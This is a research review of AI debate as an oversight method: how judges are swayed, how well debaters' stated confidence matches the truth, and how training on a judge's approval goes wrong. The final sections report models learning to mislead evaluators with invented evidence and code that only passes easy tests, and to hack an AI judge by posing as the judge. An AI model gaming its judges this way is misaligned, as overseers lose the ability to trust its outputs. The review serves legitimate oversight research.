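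Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four devices: anchoring (exploiting information the judge had seen early on), logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, or extra length. The side accusing the culprit used the device in half of the rewritten debates, and the other side used it in the rest. With the four originals, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 participants read one debate without having read the story, and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

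The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. This is half the difference between a side's win rate when it used a device and its win rate when its opponent did. For example, the first speaker won 67% of the debates in which it used a device and 50% of those in which its opponent did.

None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. There was no sign of a real difference between them, but at most 80 people judged each device. The longer speeches contained an additional reason, so their effect may not have been purely rhetorical.

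The 8.6 points probably overstate what these devices would achieve in ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues tried each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent objected to a fallacy or translated the jargon. The experiment therefore measures how much a device sways a judge when nobody points it out, while Irving and colleagues assume in their case for debate that somebody will point it out.

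Noticing the device may have helped judges resist it. The 88 judges who correctly said which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But judges answered this question after giving their verdicts, so some may have found fault with the side they had just rejected. Judges were also more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63% versus 41%). This difference is hard to interpret because each story had a fixed speaking order, and the two stories in which the innocent suspect's accuser spoke first may have been harder.

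Averaged over the two speaking orders, the participants were right only about half the time, so the arguments evidently didn't help them much. In EMBER, too, tone had the most influence on judges that had trouble telling the responses apart.

### Why more persuasive debaters can make judges more accurate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges picked the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive. If judges respond to rhetoric, we would expect the opposite. The debates used hidden science fiction stories and verified quotations, as those of Michael and colleagues had. Khan and colleagues had one model write up to 32 versions of each argument and a second model choose the version most likely to persuade a judge. They rated the persuasiveness of 20 debaters by how often they won, without considering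 which answers were right, and then measured judges' accuracy in debates between copies of the same debater.

Selection made debaters better at defending both right and wrong answers, but it helped more with right answers. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

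In consultancy, persuasiveness had the opposite effect. Arithmetic explains some of this contrast. If a consultant is equally likely to have the right or the wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the consultant's success rates when right and when wrong. A consultant who always persuades the judge therefore leaves the judge right half the time. In a debate, one side has to lose, so two very persuasive debaters don't push accuracy towards 50% in the same way. Khan and colleagues also found that selection helped wrong consultants more than right ones. They suggest that models trained on human ratings start out poor at defending falsehoods and so have more room to improve.

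The debaters' improvement seems to have come largely from evidence. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and invented fewer. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotation tool, the judge's accuracy fell. When they allowed only quotations, accuracy was higher than with quotations and arguments together, so adding arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Certainty is easier to fake than a verified quotation, so the result gives no reason to think judges would benefit from more confident debaters.

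The two studies also differed in whether both sides were equally persuasive. Khan and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, so the sides had equal skill and any advantage from style would mostly cancel out. Liu and colleagues gave the device to only one side. The results can both be true because the judge benefits when both sides argue better, but when only one side improves its rhetoric, that side benefits.

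The two studies also used different kinds of judges. Khan and colleagues gave 30 people weeks of practice and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their verdicts well. The untrained participants in the detective study each judged a single debate after a practice round. The trained judges most often made mistakes because the honest debater argued its case weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

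### Debaters who argue what they believe

A debater that believes its answer might also argue for it more effectively. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers. They asked each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145 of 300. The models debated in pairs, with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge, and won more often when they defended what they believed.

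Better arguments do not seem to explain this advantage. When GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to rate the one that went against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. The debaters may have sounded more sincere when defending their own beliefs, but the judge may also have shared those beliefs, since language models have similar training and some of the dilemmas had an answer that most people would accept. A judge inclined towards that answer would favour whoever defended it, however sure the debater sounded.

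Models that could choose a side often gave up this advantage. Carro and colleagues told the debater that the judge was a person with opposing views. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, was told that the judge was vengeful. The models tended to choose the side that would appeal to this judge over the one they believed. A debater that knows its audience may therefore choose the answer it expects to win with, even when it is free to choose either, as under the 2018 rules.

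### Judges who already have an opinion

Most debate experiments use questions the judge knows nothing about. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judges chose an answer first. The questions concerned ten scientific developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Judges said which of two general claims about the development they believed, chose between two more specific statements, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy as a consultant, and chose again.

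Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used a similar design for a subject on which people held stronger views. They had 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge specific factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure.

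| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, all judges | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Began with the true general belief | 61.7 → 70.2 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
| Began with the false general belief | 20.0 → 44.4 | 37.5 → 34.4 |
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

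On the science questions, the judges who read a debate started with accuracy well below 50%, so guessing again might explain some of their improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Of these 92 judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way, whereas random switching would have produced a ratio of about three to two. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, but with samples of this size, that difference alone could be due to chance.

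In the larger COVID-19 study, debate had an advantage of about ten points in final accuracy. The advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 5 for sceptics, and the smaller figure was not significant in the main analysis. The table shows that both groups gained about seven points from debate and differed mainly in how they responded to consultants. A formal test did not establish that the advantage of debate differed between the groups.

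A lone consultant did the most harm to judges who started out right. When the consultant argued for the false answer, these judges kept the true one only 49% of the time, and those with mainstream beliefs kept it 40% of the time. Debate better protected judges who started out right, because one debater defended the answer they had chosen. Among judges who were initially at least 70% confident, 27% of those with a right answer gave it up in consultancy, compared with 13% in debate.

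Language models were less consistent judges than people. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy and could reduce it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as people did (70%). Its accuracy reached 78.5% when it played a person with a particular background and set of beliefs and the debaters knew about this role.

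### How sure the judges were

In consultancy, judges became more confident without becoming more accurate. On the science questions, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Among judges who read a debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. If we treat the confidence ratings as probabilities, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 points to 25 in consultancy and shrank from 17 to 10 in debate.

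Rahman and colleagues found the same contrast. After consultancy, judges had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. After debate they scored 0.231, which is better but still worse than the 0.21 that someone would score by saying 70% every time and being right 70% of the time. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. The scores may make them look somewhat worse than they were. The scale ran from 0 to 100, and some judges reported less than 40% confidence in an answer they had just picked from two, so they may have been rating how sure they felt rather than estimating a probability.

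By contrast, the trained judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments were slightly underconfident after debates. They were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. On the science questions, keeping only the verdicts that met the same threshold raised accuracy from 61% to 74% among people who had read a debate. In both cases, a trainer could get more reliable verdicts by discarding the hesitant ones.

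Confidence was less useful for combining the verdicts of several judges. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. A simple majority was right in 45 groups, and a vote weighted by confidence was right in 47.

GPT-4-Turbo, used as a judge, was overconfident on the same transcripts on which Khan and colleagues' human judges were underconfident. It sometimes assigned a verdict more than 98% probability, then reversed it when the two answers were swapped. In such cases, a debater whose reward depends on the judge's probabilities would receive nearly the full reward for a win due to the order of the answers rather than its argument.

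Among copies of one model, being outnumbered affected whether a judge changed its answer more than confidence did. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and copies in the majority 8%. Minority judges told to hold the true general belief were slightly more confident than those told to hold the false one (81.5 against 78.7). They still changed their answer more often (29% against 21%), though this second difference could be due to chance. In panels of different models, minority judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

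### Checking a critic's claim or taking its word

Judges can test what an argument claims, or they can treat the speaker's opinion as evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports both in model judges. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle about how one grid of coloured cells turns into another. A critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the debaters in most experiments, the critic was free to agree. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

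Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out for itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
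| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. The gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained clear. In the other two pairings, debate made no reliable difference, and the judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as summarising the critic's disagreement like testimony when they could have tested it. For example, a critic might offer an input on which a program fails, and a judge could either trace what the program does with that input or note only that the critic objects.

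They conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and neither held in the other two, so whether each is necessary cannot be determined from these five pairings. The first condition alone might explain the results. A judge that copied a better critic would also improve, and where debate helped, the judges' scores were within three points of the critics'. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so copying it would not have helped.

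Copying the critic works only while the critic is honest. These critics could agree with a correct solution and had not been trained to win. If training rewarded a critic for every solution it got rejected, its disagreement would no longer be good evidence that the solution was wrong. A judge relying on the critic's word would then have to decide how far to trust it, and a confident tone could sway that decision. Tone should matter much less to a judge who runs the critic's example and sees whether the program fails.

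Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with or without rebuttals in at least 94% of cases. Letting each side respond to the other's certainty therefore added almost nothing, at least when critics had no reason to bluff.

### Stated confidence before human judges

None of these experiments varied how confident debaters told human judges they were. Liu and colleagues came closest, since jargon can also make a speaker seem authoritative, but a debater can use it without claiming to be sure. Khan and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues compared whole debates with other procedures, so their results combine the effects of tone, evidence and the opponent's replies.

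The detective debates would suit such a test. In otherwise identical speeches, the debater could claim to be 95% sure, claim to be 60% sure, or give no number, with each version appearing equally often on the true and the false side. A second set of debates could let the opponent challenge the number, which would show whether rebuttals restrain exaggeration or just add another confident claim. It took 369 people to detect an average shift of 8.6 points across four devices, so detecting an effect of that size from stated confidence alone would take about as many participants for that one comparison.

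## Measurements of how well debaters' stated confidence matches the truth

A judge who hears a debater claim to be 95% sure needs to know how often such claims are true. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured something close to this by asking debaters how likely they were to win. The debaters were ten models available in early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The six motions were policy questions adapted from school debating championships, such as whether governments should regulate private space activities instead of running their own.

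Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on winning and explained its reasoning. Both sides wrote their speeches for a round at the same time, so a debater placed each bet before reading its opponent's latest speech.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups. In the first, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that the copy was equally competent. In one of these three, they also told the debaters that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they let the two copies see each other's bets.

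| Set-up | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Both ended above 75% | Both ended above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates | 100% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% | 95.0% |
| Copies that knew their odds were 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% | 61.7% |
| Copies that saw each other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 93.3% |

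Average confidence rose in every set-up. In the debates between different models, all 120 final bets were above 50%, although half of the debaters had to lose. QwQ-32B's confidence rose from 79% to 93% against other models, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's stayed at about 65%.

Knowing the odds brought the average opening bet to 50.0%, but individual models ranged from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o-mini. About half of the later rise to 57.1% came from Gemini and Qwen-Max, which had both started below 50%. Part of the rise was therefore a correction toward 50%, though Qwen-Max went past that and finished at 62%. o3-mini and QwQ-32B started and ended at about 50%.

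### How bets reveal overconfidence without a judge

Only one debater can win, so the same information cannot justify both debaters' bets if they add up to more than 100%. This is true regardless of who wins or how bad the judge is.

The debaters had slightly different information because neither had read the other's latest speech, so they could both have had good reason to bet more than 50% in a particular debate. Over many debates, however, well-calibrated bets must average 50%, because half of all debaters lose. The average final bet of 83.3% was therefore 33.3 points too high. If both debaters bet 83.3%, their average Brier score is 0.36 whichever wins, compared with 0.25 if both bet 50%.

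The average bet should also stay at 50% as a debate goes on, because when a debater who is doing well raises its bet, its opponent should lower its own by about as much. One possible cause of the rise in confidence is the speech format Prasad and Nguyen required. Rebuttals and closing speeches had to explain why the debater's own side was winning, and the debater placed its bet straight afterwards.

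A further test supports this explanation. When Prasad and Nguyen asked copies of a model to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might, the average bet rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%, compared with 11 points in the ordinary debates between copies. In another test, they told the copies that their opponent was a highly skilled debater, and the average rose from 64% to 71%. Neither change lowered the opening bets, so both groups still finished about 20 points too high.

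This method cannot show which debater was overconfident or whether the one who bet more usually won. Prasad and Nguyen used six AI judges to try to establish who had won the debates between different models. The judges were unanimous in only 38% of debates and gave 72% of the wins to the side opposing the motion, so Prasad and Nguyen did not rely on the verdicts. Even if the opposing side had this advantage, it would not explain the high bets, because calibrated debaters would have bet about 72% when opposing a motion and 28% when supporting it, which still averages 50%.

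### Private and public bets

Opening bets averaged 63.5% when the other side could see them and 64.1% when it could not, a difference easily explained by chance. The final averages were also within about a point of each other. If models privately knew their chances and exaggerated for effect, their public bets should have been higher. The comparison is flawed, however, because the printed prompt for public bets includes the statement that the odds are exactly 50%, although Prasad and Nguyen describe that set-up as leaving it out.

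No judge saw the public bets, so debaters could use them only to impress or intimidate an opponent. We therefore cannot tell from this result whether a model would exaggerate its confidence to win a verdict.

Prasad and Nguyen also had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each bet with the debater's private reasoning. In debates between copies of the same model, Gemini rated about 86% of bets as matching the reasoning, whether the bets were private or public. Most of the others were higher than the reasoning supported. Prasad and Nguyen suspect that debaters bet strategically in public, because when the reasoning contained a number, 20% of public bets did not match it. But neither did 18% of private bets, so there is little evidence that an audience made the difference.

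Some debaters bet strategically. One concluded that the debate was very close, then bet more than 50 "to show how confident I am". Another expected its copy to bet high and decided to bet the maximum to increase its winnings. The instructions for the evaluator describe a game in which the loser's bet goes to the winner. This is not a proper scoring rule, because a debater does not maximize its expected winnings by betting the probability it actually assigns to winning. If the winner only gets back its own bet and takes its opponent's, a larger bet increases the possible loss but not the gain, so the best bet is zero. If the winner also gains an amount equal to its own bet, a debater should bet the maximum whenever it thinks it is more likely to win than lose.

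The bets may therefore be somewhat higher than the models' plain estimates would have been. Still, most models seem to have treated the bets as probabilities, since the bets usually matched the models' reasoning and the average fell to 50% when the debaters were given the odds.

### A chance of winning is not a chance of being right

The motions have no correct answers, so the bets cannot be used to measure whether the debaters' confidence matches the truth. The debaters also did not choose their sides, and a debater with a weak case can still have a good chance of winning. A judge who wants to know which answer is true would need each debater's probability that its answer is correct.

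The bets illustrate a problem that would affect both kinds of number. When different models debate, the one that bets more may just be a model that always bets high. QwQ-32B's final bets averaged 93% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 64%, and each model's bets varied by only a few points from debate to debate. A judge who sided with the higher bet would almost always prefer QwQ to Gemini, whatever they were arguing. College debaters are about as overconfident as the models on average, but their estimates vary far more. Debates between copies of the same model remove this difference, but the judge can then learn from a copy's confidence only if it depends on the side the copy is defending.

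### Confidence on questions with known answers

Group discussions provide a more direct test, because researchers can check the answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (May 2026), teams of ten copies of a small model each answered a question, then revised their answers twice after reading one another's reasoning. The copies in one comparison group reconsidered alone, and those in another read reasoning about unrelated problems. The copies rated their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. The questions were arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and formal logic (MMLU-Hard).

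The table shows results from the last round. The gap is the average confidence of right answers minus that of wrong ones, in points.

| Questions and model | Accuracy after discussion | Confidence after discussion | Gap after discussion | Gap after reconsidering alone | Gap after unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 97.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 14.4% | 98.1 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
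| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 89.3 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 95.1 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 59.0% | 98.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 84.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

All three models were extremely overconfident. On the arithmetic problems, Ministral's average confidence after discussion was 98.1, but it was right 14.4% of the time. Copies that reconsidered alone had an average confidence of 97.9 and were right 37.3% of the time. Discussion more than halved the model's accuracy but barely changed its stated confidence.

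The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after discussion than after reconsidering alone in all six comparisons. For Qwen on the multiple-choice questions, it was 1.4 points after discussion and 4.2 after reconsidering alone. *The Cost of Consensus* attributes this to sycophancy, in which copies that adopt a popular answer become more confident whether or not it is right. However, the gap was about as small among copies that had read about unrelated problems, which gave them no popular answer to adopt. Reading other text before answering may be enough to shrink the gap.

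### What a small gap leaves for a judge

Even a gap of 1.4 points can be useful to a judge, depending on how widely the scores vary. Suppose a model only ever gives scores of 90 or 100. A gap of 1.4 points means that the share of answers scored 100 is 14 percentage points higher among its right answers than among its wrong ones. By the formula from the judge's problem, a judge who followed the higher score would be right 57% of the time. With a gap of 4.2 points, the judge would be right 71% of the time. If the two possible scores were 50 and 100 instead, the same gaps would make the judge right 51% and 54% of the time.

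*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports confidence for 24,500 answers that models gave before any discussion, about 75% of which were right. Stated confidence averaged 99.5 for right answers and 97.2 for wrong ones, while an implicit measure of confidence averaged 91.7 and 87.1. The gap was twice as large for the implicit measure, but its scores for wrong answers also varied about three times as much as stated confidence did. Relative to that variation, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better, though neither measure did it well.

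These comparisons may make the confidence scores look more useful than they are, because they mix different questions. A model that is surer on easy questions will show a gap even if its confidence doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question, which is what a debate judge has to do. In the first round of *The Cost of Consensus*, before the copies saw one another's answers, between 79% and 96% of each model's confidence scores were exactly 100. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every copy gave the same score, so a judge comparing two such debaters would usually find their scores tied.

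*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) compared models' confidence scores as a judge would. When two models disagreed, it measured how often the one with the right answer also had the higher score. In one of the set-ups, the uncorrected scores often did not reflect which model was more knowledgeable.

### How confidence changes during a discussion

Confidence tends to rise in group discussions, as it does in debates, and it can rise more in models that end up wrong than in those that end up right. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that confidence rose by an average of 5.5 points in models that finished with a right answer and 10.5 points in those that finished with a wrong one. This narrowed the gap in confidence between the two groups by about 5 points, and the models with wrong answers ended near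 90% confidence.

Models that changed their answers became more confident even when the new answer was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. Vamosi and Forkert found a similar pattern when models discussed cause and effect. A model that kept its answer after criticism did not become less confident, while a model that gave in often became much more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own. A model that agreed at once was very confident even if the first speaker had not been.

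If models stay confident when they resist an objection and become more confident when they accept one, their final confidence contains little information about how the exchange went. In a debate with fixed sides, neither debater can give in, so a judge would mostly see debaters stay confident as they resist objections. Confidence stated before the first speech would at least not include any increase during the exchange.

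### Newer models

The models in *The Cost of Consensus* are small, and several in Prasad and Nguyen's debates were already old by late 2026. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decide whether a passage of evidence supported a claim. One copy looked for flaws, one defended the claim and one checked that the evidence covered every part of it. They answered separately, read one another's arguments and answered again. A fixed rule then combined their verdicts.

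The debaters' stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 in the first round and 0.61 in the second (chance is 0.50). Verdicts given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those given with 60% to 70% confidence, so a judge who trusted the most confident verdicts most would have favoured slightly worse answers.

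The rise in AUROC seems to conflict with the smaller gaps after discussion in *The Cost of Consensus*. But Ji had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so the improvement could have come from a second look at the evidence. The copies' confidence also depended much more on their first-round confidence than on whether they were right.

Ji also scored 3,000 of the written arguments for hedging. The amount of hedging had no detectable relationship with the copy's stated confidence or with whether its verdict was correct, so a judge who could not see the confidence numbers would have learned nothing about either from doubtful wording.

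A much stronger model still overestimated itself on harder problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model selected problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave itself a 61.7% chance on average but settled 10.3% of them. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.35, while predicting 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. However, more often than not, it gave higher probabilities to the problems it settled than to those it didn't.

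Selecting problems with high estimates may have made the model look worse. If its estimates contain random errors, this selection will tend to favor problems where the model was too optimistic. A similar selection occurs in debate when debaters choose their own answers, because each will choose the answer it rates most highly.

Models' stated confidence looks somewhat more accurate on ordinary programming tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python tasks, having each model predict whether it would solve a task before attempting it. Every model was overconfident on average, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident and better at making this distinction, while overconfidence in the GPT and Llama models showed no trend with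 capability.

### Internal token probabilities

If a model's stated confidence carries little information, its token probabilities might carry more. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) recorded token probabilities while two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, debated what score a student's essay deserved. One copy, the proposer, argued for a range of scores, and the other, the critic, attacked its argument. GPT-5-mini then rated how well each had followed its instructions, justified its claims and used evidence from the essay. It also flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or serious contradictions.

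Higher token probabilities went with better ratings, but the average correlation was about twice as strong for the proposer (0.34) as for the critic (0.18). The probabilities could also help identify critical failures, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the proposer and 0.63 for the critic. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest relationship for each.

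The proposer's tokens were also more probable than the critic's throughout the middle of the argument, by about 0.05. Keramati and colleagues suggest that supporting a position follows a more predictable path, while a critic has more possible objections to choose from. If so, a critic's lower probabilities are partly due to its role rather than to doubt about its case, and a judge who compared the two sides' probabilities directly would be biased towards the proposer.

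The ratings were another model's judgments of the quality of the reasoning. The experiment did not test whether high token probabilities led to correct essay scores, and Keramati and colleagues left mathematics and factual questions for later work. The result suggests that developers could use token probabilities to find badly made arguments, at least by proposers, but a judge cannot yet use them to tell which side is right.

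### Debaters who must defend a false answer

In group discussions, each model reports confidence in an answer it chose, not one that an experimenter assigned. Researchers could test whether an assigned debater's stated confidence is useful by assigning the same model the true answer in one debate and the false answer in another, then comparing the confidence it reports. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

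The closest evidence concerns judges. In a 2026 study of scientific developments, Carro and colleagues told some model judges to hold a true general belief about the subject and others to hold a false one. After reading a debate, judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that fitted their assigned belief than in answers that did not. Confidence seemed to be a good guide to correctness for judges with a true belief (AUROC 0.83 to 0.89). For judges with a false belief, the AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.37, so they were usually more confident when they were wrong.

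Carro and colleagues separated the two influences statistically and found that agreement with the assigned belief added 10 points of confidence, while being correct added 3.5. If an assigned side affects debaters in the same way, both would gain the 10 points, because each defends the answer it was given, and only the 3.5 points would favour the true side. This is a guess, since judges and debaters have different jobs, but it suggests that an assignment could obscure much of what a model knows.

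### Whether a judge can use the numbers

The evidence does not support taking debaters' stated confidence at face value, and a judge cannot simply learn to correct it. Ministral's average confidence was about 98 both when its copies worked alone, with 37% accuracy, and when they discussed the same problems, with 14% accuracy. A correction learned in one setting would therefore fail in the other. Correcting the average would also not break ties between two debaters who both say 100. An unusually low number may be a useful warning. Current models seldom give one, but training could change this.

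A judge might still give a little weight to which debater states higher confidence. Suppose that Ji's second-round AUROC of 0.61 also applied to two answers to the same question, and that the arguments had left the judge 70% sure of answer A. Learning that the debater for B had stated higher confidence should lower this to about 60%, so the judge would still choose A. The stated confidence could change the verdict only in a close debate.

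Even this assumes debaters like the copies in Ji's experiment, which chose their own verdicts and gained nothing by exaggerating.

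## Training runs that reward whatever convinces the judge

Training can give debaters a reason to exaggerate. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and developers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A confident tone doesn't raise the score if answers are compared with a known solution. But if the score comes from a reader's opinion, training rewards anything that sways the reader, so we should expect debaters to overstate their confidence whenever that reader prefers confident answers.

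### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a sample of a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The first model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested whether stated confidence alone affects which response reward models favour. It took responses from RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is better than the other. It attached a high confidence score to one copy of a response and a low score to another, then had reward models compare the two. They consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the response was good or bad.

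The copies differed only in their stated confidence, so a reward model of this kind rewards stated confidence directly. In the debater's problem, this means b is above zero. The study suggests this bias as a reason models trained on human feedback are overconfident, although the comparison only measures what the reward favours, not what a model learns from it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments and one based on chatbot users' general preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the light testing that people did in a pilot study. After training, 35 experienced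 readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
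| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' outputs more correct. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how well the two versions defended a mistake. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, which shows that the damage came from the flaws in the reward.

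The models mostly learned to imitate well-supported answers better. The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was convincing, and the model stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. Wen and colleagues did not measure how assertive the wording was, so a more confident tone may or may not have contributed. They did record the evaluators' confidence, and after the models were trained, more evaluators were completely certain that a wrong answer to a reading question was right. Those ratings are rough because the evaluators' bonuses did not reward honest probabilities.

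### An AI judge with nobody to object

Wen and colleagues trained small models from 2023. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reported the same pattern in a far more capable model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which they trained on competition mathematics with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model in training soon exceeded that rate. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that accepted it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton used the true answers only for measurement.

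With no critic, accuracy rose quickly, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept climbing. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when a judge supplies the reward. The model learned to skip steps, declare problems flawed and use authoritative language. It also wrote passages in which it posed as the judge or as an opponent who had found nothing wrong. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such passages, and by 60%, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

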